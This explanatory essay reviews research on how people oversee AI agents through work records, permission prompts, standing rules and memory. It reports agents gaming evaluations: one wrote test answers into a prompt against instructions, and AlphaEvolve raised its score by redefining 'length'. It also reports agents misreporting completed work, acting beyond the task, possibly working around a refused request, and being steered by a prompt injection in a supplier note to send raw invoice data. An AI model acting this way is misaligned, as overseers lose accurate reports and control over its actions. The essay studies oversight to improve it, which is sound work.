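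In one of the AgentGUI records, an agent had to improve the instructions given to a model that answers medical questions. It wrote the answers to the practice questions into the instructions, although it had been told not to. The model then scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. A reader could quickly find out how long the agent had worked and which files it had saved without realising that it had cheated. The study doesn't report whether anyone noticed the cheating without a question to guide them.

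Red marks work well only for steps that produce an error message. One VibeTrace user saw three in a long piece of research. The first marked a temporary limit on web searches, which did no harm. The other two led the user to the real problem. The agent had no tool for writing files, so it couldn't produce the web page it had promised. But an agent that assumes the wrong state of residence gets no error message, so the software doesn't mark the mistake.

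### The failures people expect to miss

Designers also need to know which failures a record should reveal. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI agents. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 descriptions of agents failing to work as their users expected and sorted them into 23 types. These were the most common:

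| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed course of work | 11.5% |
| Misreported what it had done | 10.3% |
| Used far more time or money than the task needed | 9.1% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |

These figures don't show how often agents fail in each way. People post about failures that annoy or surprise them, and they can't post about failures they never discover. They discover some failures late. For example, one agent reported that it had updated all 15 files, and the user later found that it had left one unfinished.

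Mittal and colleagues then asked 73 experienced users to each rate five types of failure. Users generally expected the more serious types to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing. The serious but hidden failures included bypassing a security control, taking a consequential action without asking, and misreporting completed work. Too much flattery was much easier to spot, and 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced it.

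The survey asked people what they expected, so nobody had to find a failure in a real record. Between 14 and 17 people rated each type of failure. Some may have judged a failure serious partly because it sounded hard to detect. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible, but this difference may also be misleading, because anyone who remembers a failure must have noticed it at least once.

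The survey also shows why asking users what they want from a record isn't enough. Before seeing any examples, participants described a time when an agent had let them down. Only about half gave a specific failure of this kind, and nobody mentioned flattery. When shown prepared examples, they recognised many more failures.

### Assumptions first, with evidence behind them

An agent's record should probably keep the agent's own account separate from what the software logged. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest showing the report alongside the plan and the log, and marking any claimed outcome that no logged action verifies. For example, "All tests pass" would carry a warning if the agent had never run a test. But their own model gave agents too much credit, so a similar automatic check could miss many unsupported claims. Mittal and colleagues suggest organizing the record around what the user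 asked for, with screenshots or short replays as evidence.

AgentGUI already has an automated manager that breaks a task into criteria and checks each one against the log and the files. In one experiment, agents had to produce 15 files from a made-up patient's records. With a small model doing the work, one check by the manager followed by another attempt raised the completion rate from 44% to 78%. The score counted only whether the files existed. Although this kind of check can find missing files, it can't catch a wrong assumption about something the user never said.

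Only the user can judge those assumptions, so they should be near the top of the record, with the most important first. Showing how much each one matters would also help. The family learns more from "Assumed weekday prices; weekend visits would add $40 to the saving" than from "Assumed weekday prices". Participants in the third Magentic-UI study also wanted to change an assumption and have the agent redo the work.

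The record should also make missing evidence obvious. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that named the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum without visiting any page to check. HANSEL would show no evidence pages for that answer, so a user could see at a glance that it needed checking. Missing assumptions should be obvious too. Two participants in the Magentic-UI study suspected that a very short list of assumptions meant something was missing, but others might think it meant nothing was left to check.

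For the dinner, the record could begin with "Two tables of four, because no table for eight was free at 7:30" and "Assumed no food allergies". The user could compare both lines with what they wanted before looking at any screenshots. But even a perfect record comes too late if the agent has already paid a non-refundable deposit.

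## Do permission prompts catch actions the user did not want?

Many agents show a permission prompt before a step like that payment, so that the user can allow or deny that single action. Because the prompt appears while the user can still stop the action, it could prevent a mistake that the finished record would show only afterward. But people often allow actions they should have refused. How often they do this depends on what the prompt shows them, and probably on how many prompts they have already answered.

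### A command without its effect

A useful prompt for the dinner might read "Pay a $200 non-refundable deposit for two tables of four?" Anyone who wanted one table would probably say no. Real prompts are often closer to "Click 'Confirm'?", which describes the agent's next action but not what it will cost the user or how it fits the request.

Coding agents have the same problem with commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, most of them from the software site GitHub. In 31 reports, a prompt that showed a command but not its effect contributed to the problem. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. Longer commands can be just as unclear. When a user asked OpenAI's agent Codex to replace one word in a file, the prompt showed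 a dense script that checked for the file, edited it and searched it. The prompt also had an option to stop asking about that editing command, which can change other files too.

In 80 reports, the user had approved actions automatically, often by switching the prompts off. We can't tell from these reports how often prompts prevent damage, because someone who stops a bad command in time has little to report. The damage can also be hard to notice afterwards. In the cases where the researchers could tell, 10% of users realised only later that something had gone wrong and 8% never realised.

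Reviewing the finished code doesn't fill this gap, because the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). For example, an agent could read a password file and send it to a stranger without changing a line of the program.

An experiment with software in place of the human reviewer suggests how much it helps to know a command's effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested an automated approver on pairs of tasks, one with a harmful command and the other with a safe counterpart. When the approver had a report of each command's effects, it blocked the command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and 1.0% of the safe ones. Without the report, it blocked 61.8% of the safe ones. A person who sees only the command would probably also struggle to tell the two apart.

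### Almost everything gets approved

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed.

Careful reviewers can have a high approval rate too. If only one request in 100 were unwanted, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Users may also reject a plan to specify what they want, rather than because they have spotted a danger. But the difference does suggest that people are willing to say no when they see a whole approach in plain words, which gives them much more to object to than a single command does.

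A better test is whether people stop a clearly harmful action. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with an obviously dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. About 17% stopped it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

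The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose and may have been less careful than usual. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not for what, which could have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% fits with people tiring of prompts, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start.

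Anthropic published these results to justify making an automated check the default instead of prompts. The check blocked 89% of the same commands. The company therefore had a reason to make prompts look ineffective, but even twice the reported rate for prompts would be worryingly low.

Asking users how they handle permission requests gives a much more reassuring picture than testing them with a planted dangerous command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, while 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said of repeated, similar requests that "after that, I stopped caring". These were different people from Anthropic's testers,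 so the figures don't show that anyone overestimated their own care.

### Allowed, but not part of the task

Plain language helps people understand a permission prompt, but they may still approve actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in everyday words, including any recipient or amount of money.

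One group of 34 people approved or denied every action separately. They approved 40% of the unrequested ones:

| Unrequested action | Share who approved it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% |
| Read private messages | 35% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% |
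| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% |

Some of these approvals were probably sincere. Most people wouldn't mind if an assistant called the airport, and some would like travel insurance. The study counted an action as unwanted if the task didn't require it, but a user might still want such an action. It seems less likely that the third of people who let the assistant permanently delete a timesheet wanted that, though the timesheet was imaginary and losing it had no consequences for them.

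An agent can also exceed its task without asking for new permissions. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another practitioner found that an agent with full permission had created extra files and edited the project's introductory document. Both agents stayed within their permissions, so a prompt about access alone would not have caught the problem.

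In the survey, 67% of practitioners said they were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. Practitioners also said the type of action affected their decision, with 69% less likely to allow deletion and 98% more likely to allow an action that only reads. Approving an action because it only reads is risky unless the prompt makes clear what the agent will read. Among the cases of harm and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues studied, 17% involved leaked secrets. A user can often restore a deleted file but can't take back a leaked password.

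Users who refuse a request also may not know whether the agent is respecting the refusal. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but carried on working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusal. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, an agent told not to open a password file could still get the password some other way, so a user might instead forbid anything that needs the password.

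### Putting the consequence in the prompt

An action can look harmless by itself and do harm only because of what came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks normal, so a prompt that shows only this step gives the user no reason to refuse.

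Their November 2026 study tested four prompts with 80 volunteers, 20 per prompt. Each participant made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, for 960 in total. The simplest prompt had a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth had the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence of the action. It showed the user's restriction at the top and, just above the buttons, a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reader could open the evidence for each part of that statement.

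| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last two prompts contained identical facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of the layout. After adjustment for the type and order of the tasks, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence layout. But the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the layout may have made no difference to approvals. People did seem to decide about five seconds faster with it.

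Most of the improvement came from adding information rather than rearranging it. Real users might gain less. The volunteers were judging another person's task, and the first two prompts did not show them the original instructions, but someone who had typed "summary totals only" an hour earlier might remember it without help.

Staying alert was also unusually easy in the experiment, because half of the requests were unsafe and 12 decisions are too few to tire most people. In ordinary use, nearly every request is harmless, and few people would keep spending 33 seconds on each.

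The consequence layout did not help when the harm depended on several earlier steps. People approved 7 of the 30 unsafe requests of this kind with either layout. One sentence may be too short to explain how a file passed through three others on its way to the auditor.

The volunteers also saw only correct statements. In a separate test without people, the software that traces these consequences flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and marked the other six as undetermined. A user who had come to rely on the statements might approve one of the missed violations with more confidence than before, much as people trusted the green ticks in the Magentic-UI studies. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should deliberately show people wrong statements and count how many they catch.

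### Does oversight wear people down?

Better prompts help only if people read them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Approving a long series of routine requests gets people used to deciding quickly, and they find it hard to switch to careful thought when a dangerous request appears. Over months, people who leave the work to an agent also lose the skills they need to judge it. The argument builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures.

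Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, the agents may learn to write confident requests that are easy to skim. Users would then scrutinize those requests even less.

The evidence is strongest for the short-term claim that people check less after many prompts. Anthropic's figures suggest this, and many practitioners say it about themselves. The training loop is a prediction, and the claim about lost skills rests mostly on studies of people who use AI to do their work, such as writing essays, rather than people who have spent months approving an agent's actions.

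One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page to read, while an agent asks for permission to act, often several steps into a plan that the user has to keep in mind. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents improve. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often, which may mean that they have adapted or only that they are paying less attention.

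Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations would help, but a tired reviewer may not read them. Employers could also require breaks, rotate people between tasks, and have staff regularly do the work without AI. They could plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic did with its testers, and give anyone who misses one a rest. Mitchell and colleagues concede that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use to judge performance. A person booking a dinner at home has no employer to apply these remedies, so the number of prompts they see depends on the product.

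It is unclear how many prompts would be best. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited, but its fatigue effect comes from a simulation, not real reviewers. Showing fewer prompts is unlikely to be enough by itself, because Anthropic's testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts.

### Fewer requests, or narrower ones

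Many commands wouldn't need approval in advance if the user could undo them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user reviews them together at the end. It interrupts the user only for sensitive access that nobody can undo, such as reading a private key. The agent can also see what each command changed and reverse its own mistakes. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and corrected the damage. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as with ordinary prompts and needed the user less.

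This probably makes better use of people's attention, because they can learn more from a list of changed files than from a command. But the tests didn't measure whether people would spot the three harmful changes in the final review, and programmers often miss silent defects in finished code. It also works only for files. Software can hold back an edit, but once an agent has sent an email or paid a restaurant, the action may be irreversible. Salerno and colleagues suggest that each prompt should show whether and how the user can undo the action, with stronger warnings when they can't.

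Commercial products offer less choice. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that they mostly relied on either frequent prompts or automated decisions that users could barely see or control. Settings could also be misleading, as the Claude chatbot sometimes acted without asking when set to "Needs approval", for example when it created an email draft. The tests were run in May and June 2026, and the products may have changed since.

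Standing rules are another way to reduce prompts, but broad ones can let more unrequested actions through. In Yan's experiment, 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, but approved 67% of the unrequested actions that reached them, compared with 40% in the group that had no rules. Overall, the share of unrequested actions they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than in that group, yet they felt just as much in control.

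Yan's experiment can't show why they approved more. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. The categories may also have been too broad for people to answer with a firm "allow" or "never". Someone who wants the agent to pay for a taxi can't choose "never" for spending, but "allow" would also let it buy the lounge pass.

Narrower permissions avoid some of this problem. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called ConLeash that offers "always allow" options of different scopes. If an agent requests permission to search a sales folder for prices, the user can allow searches in that folder only. If the agent later tries to search all of the user's personal files, which an ordinary "always allow" would permit, it has to ask again.

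Sixteen people tried ConLeash, which offers narrower permissions, and a version with ordinary permissions. They chose "always allow" for 46% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13% with the ordinary version. With ConLeash, 42% of the agent's actions fell within an earlier permission and needed no new prompt, and 15 of the 16 people preferred it. Only three had said beforehand that they read prompts carefully, so sparing them repeated prompts seems sensible. If the agent goes beyond a narrow permission, a new prompt gives the user another chance to notice, but they could still approve the action without reading the prompt. The published results don't include how often people refused in these cases.

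ConLeash also lets people write absolute rules in their own words, such as never sending a tax form to anyone else, which the software enforces even if the user has allowed similar actions. It correctly applied 45 of the 48 rules that participants wrote. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague. An agent can't get around such rules by arguing for an exception, and the user doesn't have to remember them at the right moment. But they work only for constraints that the user thinks to write down.

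## Will more capable models make interface design matter less?

A more capable model could infer some of the constraints that users don't write down. An assistant that has read a friend's email about a nut allergy could rule out unsuitable restaurants without a dietary field or a clarifying question. As models get better at this, users will probably need fewer controls and questions to convey ordinary preferences. But a model can't look up a preference that the user hasn't formed yet or a fact that only the user knows. People also give longer jobs to more capable models, so they find out later that something was missing.

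### Short requests, long files

Some experienced users already type very little. *Context Libraries* (October 2026), from the usability consultancy Nielsen Norman Group, reports on a study of people who use Claude every day. They casually dictated most of their requests and put more effort into files of background information and instructions, which the agent reads and can edit. A companion article, *The 3 Roles of Context for AI Agents*, divides this material into global context for every task, local context for one task, and ambient context, meaning raw streams such as email that the agent searches as needed.

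These users still specified what they wanted, but they had moved much of it from the request into files that somebody had to write. Programmers do the same. Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex load files of build commands and coding standards at the start of each session, according to *Agent READMEs* (2025). Ambient context, such as emails, comes closer to sparing people this effort because it exists anyway.

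Stronger models may also guess more of what people leave out, and developers can train them to ask better questions, as Pranav M R and colleagues did. But stronger models don't always handle vague requests better. On one of the three question sets used by Wen and colleagues, the agents that scored highest with complete questions lost the most points when details were missing.

### When memory gets in the way

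Giving a model memories of a user doesn't reliably produce answers that the user prefers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with 87 people and questions they had asked ChatGPT. Each person built a profile from their ChatGPT history and added events from the past month. A model then answered each question twice, once with nine relevant memories and once with none, and the person compared the two answers. Some of the answers with memory came from a model instructed to use it sparingly, and others from a model instructed to use it whenever possible.

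| Instructions for using memory | Preferred the answer with memory | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if it clearly improves the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

These figures don't show how often memory helps in everyday use, because the researchers picked the 15 of each person's 100 questions where memory had changed the answer most. The results also depended heavily on the model. Under the middle instruction, people preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory by 48.1% to 36.5%, but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without it by 59.5% to 30.7%. Some models therefore seem to use memory better than others, and later models may improve.

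Developers could easily misjudge that progress, because the AI judges in the study chose the answers with memory much more often than the users did. A company that used such a judge to tune its assistant might make it more personal than people want.

Unlike ordinary users, participants also had the advantage of seeing both answers. Suppose someone once asked for explanations suited to their profession and now wants a general overview. If the assistant applies the old preference, the answer may be accurate and well written but too narrow. A user who sees only that answer may never learn that the assistant's memory shaped it.

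Other failures are more obvious. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for audio to fall asleep to. The software retrieves the user's stored preference for music with a strong rhythm, because the request and the preference both concern music, and the model recommends fast tracks. Similarly, an assistant that knows the user is vegetarian might choose a vegetarian restaurant for a dinner with seven people who aren't.

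### Preferences that have changed

Memories also go out of date. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on six months of conversation with each of 360 simulated users. In one example, a user who likes philosophical discussion in the form of questions becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct advice. She mentions the new job but not the new preference, and the model has to choose which of five replies suits her now.

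The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8% of the time. The questions were unusually hard because the researchers kept only those that five models got wrong without the history. The mistakes are more informative than the score. Errors spread evenly over the four wrong replies would have matched the user's old preference a quarter of the time, but all 25 models chose it more often than that.

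Better search wouldn't have fixed this. Two of the newest models did no better when they received only the relevant conversations. But when the researchers added one sentence that stated the change, accuracy rose by 11 to 22 points. Asking the user for that sentence would take a few seconds.

In some cases nobody could have been sure of the answer, because the software that simulated the users determined what each life event would change. Becoming a chief executive, for example, could just as well make someone want more philosophy. This makes the test a less reliable measure of the models' ability, but it is also another reason to ask users what they want.

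To make the simulation realistic, Li and colleagues also followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants rated six related preferences before an experience they had planned and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of these events, between two and five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. An assistant that assumes preferences haven't changed will usually be right, so its user has little reason to keep checking.

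Several other tests from 2026 found that models have trouble with wishes people don't state. In *LifeSim*, even after a long history, models handled stated intentions well but did much worse with implicit ones. *Towards Natural Personalization* found that even capable models followed preferences less well as the history grew and people expressed themselves less directly. *AlpsBench*, which uses real conversations, also found that models had trouble with implicit information and changing preferences.

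### Eight headings from one sentence

If better models can work out what people mean, structuring a request should help less. In March 2026, Peng tested this in *Structured Intent as a Protocol-Like Communication Layer*, using a format called 5W3H with eight headings: what, why, who, when, where, how to do it, how much, and how it should feel. The user writes one sentence for "what", and an AI fills in the other seven.

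Three models did 60 tasks, such as writing a Tokyo travel guide, in Chinese, English and Japanese. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the user's likely intent.

| Model | One sentence | Expanded to eight headings | Gain | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.96 | 4.96 | 1.01 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 4.66 | 4.83 | 0.18 | 52% |
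| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.78 | 4.99 | 0.22 | 98% |

The model with the lowest starting score gained by far the most. Peng calls this "weak-model compensation" because the structure makes up for what a weaker model can't infer. But GPT-4o also started below Claude, and it gained slightly less than Claude did because of its results in Japanese. The eight headings lowered its score on business and technical tasks in that language, perhaps because they required more than it could deliver. In the other two languages, it gained more than Claude.

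A simpler explanation, suggested by the last column (calculated from Peng's scores), is that Claude started too close to the top of the scale to gain much. It could gain at most 0.22 points, and it gained nearly all of them. Gemini also gained nearly all it could but started much lower. Peng acknowledges that this ceiling could explain part of the pattern. On a harder test, Claude might gain a lot from structure or nothing. "Weak" also means only that a model scored low on one-sentence requests, not that it was older, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was newer than GPT-4o. All three models date from 2024 or 2025, so the results provide little evidence about the best models of late 2026.

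An AI wrote seven of the eight headings after reading one sentence, so the extra detail included its guesses about the user. Another AI then guessed whether the answer suited that user, so no real person's wishes entered the experiment. In Peng's earlier study, *Does Structured Intent Representation Generalize?* (2026), which used three Chinese models, plain requests scored higher than expanded ones in English (4.49 against 4.23) and Japanese (4.64 against 4.39). The judge in that study checked answers to expanded requests against everything in the longer prompt, but checked answers to plain requests only against a likely intent it inferred. The apparent value of structure can therefore depend on what the judge compares the answer with.

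### Fifty people and their own tasks

In Peng's user study, fifty people each chose a real task of their own and gave it to the AI model they normally used. They first sent one sentence, then the AI's expanded version of it, and finally that version with their own changes. Average satisfaction rose from 3.16 to 3.66 and then to 4.04 on a five-point scale. Participants also reported needing 1.62 rounds of conversation with the format, compared with 4.05 without it.

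Everyone used the three versions in the same order, so these gains could have other causes. By the third attempt, participants had read two answers to their question and had probably worked out more of what they wanted. Peng calls this a fundamental limitation. Half of the participants should have started with the expanded version.

Participants chose their own tasks, which made the requests realistic, but no two people did the same thing and nobody had a list of what a good answer needed. So the study can't show whether the final answers met more of people's requirements or only pleased them more. Most participants worked in technology. Peng recruited them through personal networks and social media, and also created the format and the website that expands the requests.

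About a third of participants said the AI's additions needed no changes, and half changed one or two headings. Peng takes this as a sign that the additions were accurate. It could equally mean that people accepted reasonable suggestions they had no strong feelings about.

### Wishes that form along the way

Even a model that could guess people's preferences perfectly couldn't guess one they haven't formed yet. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) reports an example from nine practitioners who were deciding how to check a language model's output. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but their criteria changed as they graded, which the researchers call criteria drift. Some criteria depended on the outputs people had seen, so nobody could have written a complete list at the start.

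*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found something similar in work that lasted much longer. It followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months with AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes programs and keeps improving the best ones. The user describes the problem, supplies a simple first program, and defines a score for judging each new program. AlphaEvolve may then run for days and produce tens of thousands of programs.

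The mathematicians often knew their goal but not how to score progress towards it. In one case, the agent solved the easy versions of a problem and then struggled, because the score didn't show whether it was getting closer. The mathematician and the research team discussed giving partial credit and adding penalties. In another case, the agent raised its score by changing what "length" meant. Users revised their instructions after seeing results like these. Bäuerle and colleagues call this process of discovering and refining a goal by working with the system "intentmaking".

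Nielsen, in *Intentmaking, Sensemaking, and AI Boundary Objects* (June 2026), divides intent into three layers. Aspirational intent is the loose ambition, such as improving customer retention. Operational intent is the criteria and trade-offs that make the ambition concrete, such as whether success means fewer cancellations or customers who are less annoyed. Instrument intent is the goal in a form the AI can work on. For the dinner, the aspirational intent might be an evening that brings old friends back together, the operational intent a quiet table for eight at $50 a head, and the instrument intent the filters the agent sets on a booking site.

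A capable model could probably take over most of the third layer and suggest much of the second. AlphaEvolve already has an assistant that turns a plain description into a full experiment, using advice from people who know the system well. But if the user hasn't decided whether quiet matters more than price, the model can only offer a choice. Better models can help people decide sooner by quickly producing good alternatives, which makes it more important for the interface to let people compare them.

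Nielsen thinks the same process applies to advertising campaigns, drug development and software, but that goes further than the evidence. Bäuerle and colleagues studied experts working on unsolved problems with DeepMind's own product, and had no comparison group. They also distinguish open-ended discovery from ordinary work with coding agents, where they say the user's intent is "largely known" and the difficulty is communicating it. Many everyday requests are closer to that ordinary work. For example, someone with a firm budget only needs to remember to mention it.

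### Mistakes that run for days

In a chat, a misunderstanding usually leads to one bad answer. An agent that plans a reunion could book flights, a hotel and three restaurants for the wrong weekend before anyone checks its work. Even if more capable models misunderstand less often, people will trust them with longer jobs, so each misunderstanding can waste more work.

AlphaEvolve's designers dealt with this by adding a short test. Before starting a run of several days, users try the setup on a small scale and look at the resulting scores and pictures, while a second AI checks for known ways to cheat the score. One mathematician deliberately didn't think too hard about the first version because it was "easier to see what it guessed and then try and correct it". That approach is sensible when a wrong guess wastes only a minute, as it does with this test.

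Users may also lose track of what they wanted. Some of the mathematicians created many slightly different experiments and then struggled to remember how they differed. Nielsen suggests saving a record of the user's thinking when a long job starts and showing it again when the results arrive. Users could then compare the results with that record, although neither Nielsen nor the DeepMind team tested whether this helps users notice errors.

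Nielsen also predicts that "smarter systems will find smarter loopholes" in whatever goal people give them. If so, the remaining mistakes will be fewer but harder to see. He offers no evidence that this happens as models improve. A model that understands people better might recognise that they wouldn't want it to use the loophole.

### Instructions for an agent that never stops

Some agents no longer wait for a request. In *3 AI Interaction Styles* (October 2026), Nielsen distinguishes turn-taking AI, which answers questions; task agents, which finish assigned jobs; and always-on agents, which fill a role and start work on their own. He expects people to move between the three. According to AI Guild Blue's *Stop Designing the Chat Box* (2026), OpenAI announced an always-on agent called Dots in September 2026 and advised reviewing any consequential work.

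Users of such an agent write standing instructions, which apply to situations that haven't happened yet. "Book dinner for the eight of us every first Friday, at most $50 a head" may work well for months. Then one friend moves away and another develops an allergy, but the agent keeps booking as before. If the user had requested each dinner separately, they would have thought about it each month and might have remembered what had changed.

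The people in the Nielsen Norman Group study had this problem with their files. They often wrote a file once and used it for months, by which time much of it no longer matched how they worked. They rarely edited the files and often couldn't find them. Some kept running scheduled routines that they had gradually stopped trusting. These were expert users, and the consultancy expects less experienced people to have more trouble and notice it less. It sells courses on managing such files, so it has a financial interest in the problem. The study didn't measure how many mistakes the outdated instructions caused.

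Standing rules can also be hard to write, and most of those in Yan's experiment on permissions just told the assistant to ask. AI Guild Blue proposes an "interruption contract" for always-on agents, in which the user decides which actions the agent may take silently, which it should summarize for later, and which warrant an interruption. The rules stay visible and easy to edit. This would limit interruptions, but nobody has shown that people write good thresholds or read the summaries. An outdated rule would also cause no interruption, because the agent would be doing what the rule allowed.

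An interface could make old rules easier to notice by showing them when they take effect. The booking confirmation might read "Table for eight, under the rule you last confirmed in March". If the agent finds from an email that one of the friends has moved abroad, it could ask whether the table should still be for eight.
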